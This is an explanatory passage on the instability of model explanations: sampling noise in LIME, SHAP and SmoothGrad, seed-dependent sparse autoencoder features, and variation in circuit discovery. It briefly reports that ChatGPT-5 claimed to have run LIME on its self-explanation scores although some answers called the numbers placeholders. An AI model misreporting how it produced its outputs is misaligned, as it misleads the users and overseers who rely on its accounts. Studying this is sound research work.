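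SmoothGrad averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the input. In the loan model, the slope for card use is 2 for every copy, so its average is the same in every run. When the noise added to the input has a standard deviation of 1, the slope for missed payments averages 0.25 and varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.32. The standard error of that average is 0.046 with 50 copies and 0.011 with 800.

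These figures follow from a general rule. If $n$ independent draws each have variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The standard error is the square root of this:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many runs of the model, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

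LIME's weights follow the same rule approximately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, consider a version in which a coin flip decides whether each feature stays or goes. The variance of a weight is then roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_i) \approx \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\, n},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average closeness weight and $s^2$ is the average weighted squared gap between the model and the fitted line. If $s^2$ is 0.04 and $\bar\pi$ is one half, 800 altered inputs give a standard error of 0.02. If the model were exactly linear, $s^2$ would be zero and LIME would have almost no noise. All three methods are noisy mainly where a straight line fits the model badly.

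Some methods begin a search at a random starting point instead of averaging random draws. Meaningful Perturbation, for instance, looks for the smallest part of an image that, when blurred, stops the model from recognising the object. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that the method's heat maps change with the starting point. The square-root rule doesn't apply here, because a longer search may settle more firmly on one of several solutions. Searches for counterfactuals can produce different results for the same reason, and random starts also affect the features that researchers find inside networks.

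### How small errors change a ranking

Suppose two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.28, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between the estimates averages 0.02 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} = 0.028$. It falls below zero, which puts the features in the wrong order, with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.028}\right) \approx 0.24,$$

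where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Errors of about 7% in the scores thus reverse the order in 24% of runs. Two separate runs contradict each other 36% of the time. With sixteen times as many samples, each standard error falls to 0.005 and the order is wrong in only about 0.2% of runs.

In a list of ten features whose true scores are 0.02 apart, a typical run would put about two of the nine neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Errors may also be linked, because when Shapley estimates must add up to a fixed total, an overestimate for one feature tends to come with an underestimate for another. If the two errors in the example were exact opposites, the order would be wrong in 31% of runs.

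In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how random sampling changes LIME's explanations of a random forest of 500 trees that classifies breast tumours from 30 features. They ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 altered inputs per run, and recorded the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

They also compared the feature lists from 20 runs in pairs, and the top feature was the same in 61% of the pairs. All 20 runs had the same two features in the first two places, so one must have come first in 15 runs and the other in five. This is very close to the swap rate in the invented example.

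These runs used only a fifth of LIME's default of 5,000 altered inputs. By the square-root rule, the default would have a little under half the noise. Even 5,000 isn't always enough. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), Burger, Chen and Le explained text classifiers with between 1,000 and 7,000 altered documents and compared the results with the explanation at the default setting. They differed by 16% to 28.5% on average, depending on the dataset. The paper also warns that earlier work with only 500 altered documents greatly exaggerated LIME's instability.

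LIME is quite stable on some problems. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran it 50 times on each of two defendants in the COMPAS data and found that it consistently picked the same five features. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 photographs gave an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measures agreement only on the order of the ten regions with the highest average scores, so it doesn't count regions that enter or leave the top ten.

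Instability is worse when a model has many inputs. Zhou and colleagues explained a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. For one patient, two runs had the same top feature only 37% of the time. Visani and colleagues saw a related problem in a credit model with 100 features, where LIME gave almost all of them similar, low scores. Distances between points become nearly equal when there are many features, so LIME can't separate near inputs from far ones. Features with similar scores are also the most likely to swap places in the ranking.

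LIME's stability also depends on the type of model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) compares LIME's stability for a neural network and for XGBoost across the same datasets and finds a correlation of only about 0.43. An analyst therefore can't assume that LIME will be stable on one model because it was stable on another.

### Reducing the noise

**Adaptive sample sizes.** S-LIME increases the number of altered inputs until a new run would probably select the same features. Before the lasso adds each feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the runner-up to be chosen again. If it isn't, S-LIME calculates how many altered inputs the test would need, draws them and restarts the selection. For example, if the two candidates have estimates of 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard error of 0.02, S-LIME would need about 11 times as many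 altered inputs to reduce the chance that the next run reverses their order to 5%.

With a limit of 10,000 altered inputs, S-LIME chose the same top four features in the same order in all 20 runs on the tumour case, but fifth place varied between two features with almost equal influence. The method needs a limit because no sample size can reliably separate features that are exactly tied. Showing a tie in the explanation would be more informative than giving an arbitrary order.

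**Bayesian intervals.** Slack and colleagues' BayesLIME and BayesSHAP give a range for each feature's weight instead of a single number. They treat the model's output as a linear function of the features plus an error, and estimate which weights are plausible given the altered inputs drawn so far. In one COMPAS example, the ranges overlapped after 100 altered inputs, so it was unclear which feature mattered most, but after 2,000, one feature clearly mattered most.

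The researchers tested the 95% ranges by computing them from 100 altered inputs and checking whether they contained the weight from a run with 10,000. BayesLIME's ranges contained it in 91% to 97% of cases and BayesSHAP's in 88% to 98%, depending on the dataset or image class. The ranges are therefore fairly reliable as a measure of sampling noise. They can't show whether LIME's weight describes the model well, because the test treats LIME's weight from the larger run as correct.

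The same calculation predicts how many altered inputs a user will need for a range of a given width. In the talk *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, Slack (2022) gave the example of an image that needs 7,634 for a width of 0.01. Halving the width would take about four times as many, or roughly 30,000. The number also varies between inputs, and for handwritten digits it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting that Slack and colleagues tried. A single default number will therefore waste computation on some inputs and leave the explanations of others too noisy.

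Another option is to choose the altered inputs instead of drawing them at random. BayesLIME can pick those whose outputs it predicts with the least certainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, its estimate of its own error settled after a couple of hundred runs of the model, compared with more than 1,000 for random draws.

Another option is to remove the random draws. One version of LIME uses only real training cases near the input. This makes it repeatable, but Visani and colleagues point out that it may fit badly where there are few such cases. *ITL-LIME* (2025) adds real cases from a related dataset. For one neural network, the average overlap between the features chosen in different runs was 0.79 for LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME and 1 for ITL-LIME. A method with no random draws should score 1 on this test even if its explanations are poor.

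Stadler and colleagues use the theory of experimental design to choose the altered inputs that determine a regression's coefficients most precisely. This can save many runs of the model, but it can also change the answer. To fit a straight line between −1 and 1, the standard optimal design puts half the points at each end. For the function $x^3$, this gives a slope of 1, whereas evenly spread points give 0.6. The design is efficient if the model is close to linear, but otherwise it replaces random error with a fixed error that can't be detected by rerunning the explanation.

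Many programs improve their Shapley estimates by sampling masks in pairs, where the second mask keeps exactly the features that the first removes. Orders of arrival can also be paired, each with its reverse. For $x_1x_2$, averaging a single order with its reverse gives each feature its true value of one half.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing helps. Any value function $v$ splits into an odd part, which changes sign when a mask is replaced by its opposite, and an even part, which stays the same. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, and pairing cancels the even part. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, models only the odd part and was the most accurate in the paper's benchmark when it could use many samples. Pairing wastes computation if $v$ has no even part, because the output for a mask already determines the output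 for its opposite. *Adalina* (2026) derives the exact condition under which pairing reduces the error.

Witter and colleagues reduce noise with Tree MSR, a method that fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on the sampled masks and calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then uses sampling only to correct the trees' errors. With 40 model runs per feature, its squared error averaged over eight datasets was 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than that of a popular method based on random orders. Since squared error usually falls in proportion to the sample size, KernelSHAP would need roughly 6.5 times as many runs to match it. Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP with very few samples, because the trees have too little data to learn from. The experiments used a single reference input, so they don't measure the noise from background data.

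A simpler improvement is to avoid drawing the same mask twice. Seven features have only 128 possible masks, and for a plain average, drawing 96 of them without repeats gives half the standard error of 96 draws that allow repeats. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) applies this idea to KernelSHAP and also estimates the variance of each Shapley value. The method is about as accurate as an existing program that allows repeats, so its main advantage is the variance estimate.

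An analyst who can't change the software can still rerun it and report how much the explanations vary. Visani and colleagues propose two scores for this. One is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, and the other compares the confidence intervals of the features' coefficients across runs. A few runs may be enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how far apart the features' scores lie across runs, and its results for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs made the features look somewhat more distinct than they were.

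### What a fixed seed and more samples can't do

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random draws. If the analyst fixes it, every run uses the same draws and gives the same explanation. This lets an auditor reproduce the explanation but doesn't make it more accurate. In the example with scores of 0.30 and 0.28, 24% of seeds give the wrong order, and an analyst who fixes one of them will get the wrong order every time.

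A fixed seed also allows selective reporting. Someone who tries five seeds has a 75% chance of finding at least one that ranks the weaker feature first. A bank that did not want to name a particular reason for a refusal could report only that run, and anyone who checked it could reproduce it exactly.

More samples do improve accuracy, but only for the method's own target quantity. For methods $A$ and $B$, the difference between their estimates for one feature is

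$$\hat\phi_A - \hat\phi_B = (\phi_A - \phi_B) + (e_A - e_B),$$

where $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the targets and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the errors. More samples shrink the errors and leave the gap between the targets unchanged. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero reference, a precise Shapley estimate will be close to $(1/2, 1/2)$ and a precise estimate of integrated gradients close to $(1/3, 2/3)$. This is why the methods that Krishna and colleagues compared still disagreed after they had raised the sample sizes.

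Zhang and colleagues created data in which different features matter in different regions, trained a random forest on it and ran LIME 100 times in each region. In some regions, LIME mostly picked the features that divide the regions and missed those that matter locally. When they made the neighbourhood ten times narrower in one such region, LIME found the local features. More samples at the original width would only have made LIME pick the dividing features more consistently.

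Settings can matter more than the random seed. Bansal and colleagues scored each LIME heat map by how quickly a network recognises an image as the pixels the map ranks highest are added to a blank one. Changing the number of regions that LIME divides an image into moved the average score 130 times as much as changing the seed. This ratio understates the seed's importance for a single image, because the researchers averaged the scores over 1,735 images before comparing them. If the seed's effects on different images are independent, that averaging shrinks them about 42-fold.

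### Explanations that language models write

A language model's explanation of its own answer can also change from run to run, because the model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one.

*LIFT* (2025) trains a language model to predict the risk of truck driving and asks it ten times to identify the most important risk factors. At a temperature of 1.0, the scores of some factors overlapped considerably between runs, so their order was unstable. The overlap shrank as the temperature fell towards zero. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests counterfactuals that models write for their own predictions. A temperature of 1.0 made little difference to the overall results there, although individual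 explanations can change even when overall results don't.

A temperature of zero works much like a fixed seed, but it doesn't protect against changes in the prompt. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. They also asked each model to score how much every field or word contributed to its answer. They used ten datasets and set the temperature to zero, and their overall measures varied by less than 5% over five repeats.

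The next test compared three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that included ten worked examples. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B, Kendall's tau between the rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. Since the temperature was zero, random sampling can't explain much of this disagreement. Some of the differences may be legitimate. Each prompt asked for the answer and the explanation together, and a model that reasons step by step may reach the same answer in a different way.

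But the models' scores also conflicted under a single prompt. Rankings of whole fields often barely correlated with rankings built from the scores of the words in those fields. When the researchers asked how the models had calculated their scores, ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME and quoted the formulas, although some of its answers called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama described several different procedures for records in the same dataset. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the models had used a formal attribution method.

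The prompts deliberately left open how to calculate the scores, so these explanations don't estimate a defined quantity as LIME's do. Averaging a hundred of them would give a stable estimate of what the model tends to write, which may not be what determined its answer. Testing what did requires changing the records and seeing whether the answer changes. Teofili and colleagues did this with methods similar to LIME, which produced more faithful explanations but needed many more calls to the model. Their compromise, Ellmer, tests only the features that the model names most often across the three prompts. It was almost as faithful as the full methods and reduced the number of calls by up to a factor of ten.

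## Why features and circuits found inside a network vary

Researchers can also explain a model by looking inside it. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Some explanations describe what the activations represent, and others identify the parts of the network that carry out a task. Both kinds can change between runs for the same reasons attribution scores do. In this research, a "feature" usually means a pattern in the activations, such as one that appears when the text contains a legal citation, rather than an input such as income.

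### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If $h$ is the vector of activations, the SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

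Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction in the space of activations. The function $\sigma$ removes negative strengths and sets most of the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i |z_i|,$$

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. SAEs of this type usually use the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A TopK SAE has a limit instead of a penalty: it keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero.

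A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries of features. Suppose the activations are vectors of length 1, spread evenly over all directions in a plane, and the SAE has three features but may use only one at a time. The average squared error is lowest, at 0.29, when the features point 120° apart. Turning all three by 20° gives a different dictionary with exactly the same error, so the starting weights determine which one training produces. If the activations pointed in only three directions, a dictionary of those three would be the only one with no error.

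Training can also end at a local optimum, a dictionary that no small change to the weights would improve even though a better one exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the differences they found to these local optima.

### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the features of the two dictionaries using an algorithm that maximizes their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same counterpart,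 with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Shared features can therefore differ in direction by up to about 46°.

Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

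The features learned by TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than those learned by ReLU SAEs, even with a similar number of active features. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% of features shared across seeds on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, but they used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active at once, and it rose with longer training.

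Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it was a good predictor of where it would be active. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to characters inside words, often in foreign-language text. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model never lies. A single dictionary isn't enough for such a check, because a feature missing from one run may turn up in the next.

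### Changing the training objective

The usual SAE objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, whether or not the later layers use them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried an objective based on the model's output. They replaced the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model and minimised

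$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\sum_i |z_i|,$$

where $y$ is the model's original distribution over the next word and $\hat y$ is the distribution with the SAE in place. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. A third objective added the reconstruction error at all later layers, to keep the rest of the computation close to the original.

They compared one SAE of each type on the same layer of GPT-2 small. All three reduced the model's accuracy by a similar amount.

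| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Similar features with a new seed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activations | 69 | 26,000 | Yes |
| Match the output | 28 | 22,000 | No |
| Match the output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | Yes |

Braun and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained to match the network's output needed fewer than half as many active features as a standard SAE, and many of its features were unlike any in the standard dictionary. The change of training objective caused this difference. The researchers also found one direction that the standard SAE reproduced faithfully although it mattered little to the output. An SAE trained on both the output and later layers mostly ignored that direction.

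The output-only objective also made the features depend more on the seed. Later layers can turn different activations into the same output, so many sets of features satisfy the objective equally well. Requiring the later layers' activations to match too ruled out enough of these sets that the features became similar across seeds again.

### What the unstable features contain

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. They classed 52% of features as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% as unstable,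 meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because the test is easier to pass. It compares only the decoder directions, and the dictionaries are smaller.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features and measured the damage. Stable features are active more often, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. By their figures for average activity, four unstable features together are active more often than one stable feature, so the difference in frequency can't explain the result.

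Stable and unstable features also differed in content. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, such as word fragments, for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. They mentioned phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

So most of what an SAE captures about typical text seems to be reproducible. But both damage measures are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare situations would hardly affect them. Someone auditing a model for rare behaviour can't assume that the unstable features are unimportant.

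Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered similar parts of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often divide up the same region in different ways. They tested this on artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs with different seeds recovered those almost perfectly. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the SAEs' features for that plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

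The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable features cover a region with roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole activation space. A random region of that size would capture about 60% of the features' spread, so some of the match between seeds would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that some unstable features may arise in other ways.

They also measured how stability varies with the type of SAE. The table shows versions with about 60 active features per token. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

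| SAE type | Unstable features | Stable features | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 0.3% | 81.0% | 0.833 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 2.8% | 71.6% | 0.876 |
| JumpReLU | 3.4% | 62.0% | 0.884 |
| TopK | 9.8% | 52.2% | 0.892 |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active features, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Choosing the most stable type of SAE here means accepting the worst reconstruction. Longer training reduced the share of unstable TopK features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

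Pooling several runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE had many more stable features and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. This method requires training several dictionaries to get one.

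### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task. Most research treats the network as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads, which move information between words, and the edges carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when divided this way, and researchers look for a small set of them that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on the task.

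Suppose the task is to complete "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. The search has four steps:

1. **Intervene.** Run the model on the original prompt $x$ and on a corrupted prompt $x'$ with a different year. Then run the original prompt again, but replace the signal on one edge $e$ with its value from the corrupted run.
2. **Score the edge.** Its score $S(e)$ is the change in the output, for instance in the probability of a correct number.
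3. **Average** the scores over many prompts.
4. **Prune.** Keep the edges with the largest average effects and remove any that no longer lead anywhere.

The exact calculation needs a separate run for every edge and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates each effect by multiplying the change in an edge's signal by the gradient of the output. A popular refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does.

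A small change in the scores can change which edges are kept, as with LIME's choice of top features. The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. If each circuit has two edges and they share one, the index is 1/3.

### New data and new methods

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change in practice. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were the greater-than task above, subject-verb agreement, and indirect object identification, in which the model reads that Anna and Ben went to a shop and Ben gave a drink to someone, and should answer "Anna".

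The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts in GPT-2 small was often about half its mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), it often exceeded the mean. Exact scores can vary without any error because an edge can matter for some prompts and not for others, but this variation makes the average depend on which prompts the researcher uses. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean.

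To see how this affects the circuits, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task. Each one is a random sample, with repeats, from the original prompts, and leaves out about 37% of them. The researchers ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs. The average overlap was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means that about 72% of the edges in each also appear in the other.

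Overlap was higher between circuits from newly generated datasets, averaging 0.790, and it averaged 0.799 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. The second average leaves out verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to reword, so the averages are not fully comparable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets.

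Changing the method had a larger effect in some cases. For the instruction-trained Llama model, the researchers compared circuits from seven configurations with a median circuit. On the greater-than task, the circuit from one configuration had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. One of these two circuits has 28 edges, the other has 10, and they share three. Both reproduce the model's answer on about 80% of prompts.

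Two settings differed between these circuits. The 28-edge circuit used the mean score across prompts and replaced each edge's signal with an average value, while the 10-edge circuit used the median score and took the replacement signal from the corrupted prompt. A third circuit used the mean score and the corrupted prompt. All 16 of its edges are in the 28-edge circuit, so it shares at most three edges with the 10-edge circuit, an overlap of no more than 0.13. Most of the difference therefore comes from using the median instead of the mean.

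An edge's mean and median effects across prompts can differ widely because they are different quantities, not two estimates of the same one. If an edge changes the output by 1 on 40% of prompts and by 0 on the rest, its mean effect is 0.4 and its median effect is 0. A circuit based on means will probably include the edge, and one based on medians will leave it out.

The lowest overlap, 0.071, came from indirect object identification, where a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit shared one edge. Two settings again differed, how effects were estimated and how they were averaged. This case is weaker evidence that a model's behaviour has several good explanations, because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts.

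The changes in these experiments have different causes, and more data would remove only one of them.

| What changes | Why the circuit changes | Would more prompts help? |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | Sampling noise | Yes |
| Gradient estimates instead of exact interventions | Approximation error | No |
| Median instead of mean | Different target quantity | No |
| The replacement signal | Different target quantity | No |

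The corruption can also be random noise added to the input. The circuit then depends on the noise's strength, because stronger noise tests the model's response to larger changes, much as a wider neighbourhood does in SmoothGrad.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even with unlimited data and a fixed method, more than one explanation may satisfy the stated criteria. This is called non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues point out that the bootstrap experiments can't establish it, because sampling noise and approximation error also make circuits vary.

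Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for it directly in an earlier paper from the same group, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks so small that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise added to them, so a shortage of data can't explain the results.

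There are many ways to build XOR out of simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. An explanation of a network that computes XOR should identify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

The researchers tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates so that the gates' values always matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of about 536 valid readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

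The other strategy started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that implement it. To test a match, a researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the neurons and checks whether the outputs still agree. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed this test perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

These totals overstate the variety somewhat. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one neuron, and the same algorithm in a different set of neurons counts as a conflicting explanation. But the two algorithms involve different steps, and the test could not show which one the network uses.

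Among networks where the search found any interpreted circuits, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also tried choosing the simplest explanation, but this did not narrow the choice to one either.

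It isn't clear how far this applies to large language models, where nobody can check every circuit. The researchers also trained one larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### More accurate scores

Two papers from 2026 try to make circuits more stable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, change the way of scoring edges. EAP-IG divides the path between the two prompts into $K$ steps and gives the gradient at every step the same weight. For a signal $a$ and an output $M$, the score is

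$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}.$$

But the signal may change a lot in some steps and very little in others. The new method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the signal during that step, a quantity called conductance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big).$$

EAP-IG and CEAP can rank the same parts of a computation differently. For example, let an input $x$ go from 0 to 1, and let the output be $y_1^2 + 1.2\,y_2^2$, where $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = x^2$. The $y_1$ term adds 1 to the output and the $y_2$ term adds 1.2. With many steps, EAP-IG scores $y_1$ at 1 and $y_2$ at 0.8, which puts them in the wrong order. CEAP gives the correct scores of 1 and 1.2. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks the parts of such a sum by the size of their contributions, and that EAP-IG may not.

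For each task, they then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. On four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and both methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. The proof is about how edges are ranked and doesn't imply that scores will vary less from sample to sample, so the evidence for greater stability comes from these experiments.

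CEAP does not remove the differences between wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no shared edges between circuits from different groups. The variation here probably reflects the model itself, which seems to do the same task differently depending on the wording. A circuit averaged over all the prompts would depend on the mix of wordings and might describe none of them well.

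This variation also affects attempts to control a model through its circuits. Wu and colleagues found a circuit using one prompt, then altered it to encourage plural verbs. On another prompt, the same change encouraged singular verbs. They doubt that researchers can ever find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

### Certified circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run existing circuit search methods 1,000 times, each time after deleting each example from the data with probability $p$. The final circuit contains only the components that appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, where $\tau$ is usually 85% to 95%.

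The method comes with a guarantee against changes to the data. If someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples, a run can change only if at least one altered example survives the deletion. The chance that none survives is at least $p^r$, so a component's share of the runs can fall by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half as long as

$$p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau.$$

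With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings for image models, the guarantee covers one changed image in a set of 50. On the greater-than task, $p = 0.99$ extends it to 59 changes, but the researchers had only 100 prompts, so each run used one prompt on average.

Anani and colleagues prove that a certified component still appears in a majority of runs within this limit, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit itself can't change. Suppose a component appears in every run, and someone adds an image that makes the search drop the component whenever the image is present. With $p = 0.6$, the image is present in 40% of runs, so the component's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% required for certification, so the component drops out of the certified circuit.

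The circuits were very consistent when the researchers changed only the random seed. Across 40 seeds for each of 100 ImageNet classes, the average overlap between circuits was 0.973. This figure is not comparable with the 0.561 from the bootstrap experiments, because changing the seed changes the random deletions but not the images. Each circuit already combines 1,000 runs, so we would expect little sampling noise.

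The figure also doesn't cover changes in method. Anani and colleagues tried three rules for scoring the parts of an image network. The most accurate certified circuit kept 34%, 50% or 59% of the network's channels, depending on the rule. Certifying a circuit makes the result of one rule more stable but doesn't help a researcher choose between the rules.

Certified circuits were also smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, their accuracy was 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. For digital watches, the certified circuit kept channels that respond to watch faces and dropped some that respond to hands and wrists.

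It is doubtful whether this makes the certified circuits better explanations. If the model does use wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without them describes a different and perhaps more sensible model. On a set of very difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model only 7%, so the circuits can't be reproducing what the model does there. The test also gave each circuit only images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would get a perfect score.

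### What a stable result can show

High stability across seeds rules out a lucky or unlucky random draw as the explanation for a result, but it is weak evidence that the result is correct or the only one possible. For the XOR network, a program that checked the circuits in a fixed order and stopped at the first perfect one would return the same circuit every time, even though 84 other circuits pass the same test.

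Low stability can be more informative. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so a researcher who relied on them might have believed the features were meaningful. But very few features reappeared with a new seed.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds together with reconstruction error. It warns that SAEs of two different types can differ less than SAEs of the same type trained with different seeds, in which case comparing one run of each may be misleading. It also advises presenting a dictionary as one valid approximation, not as the model's true features.

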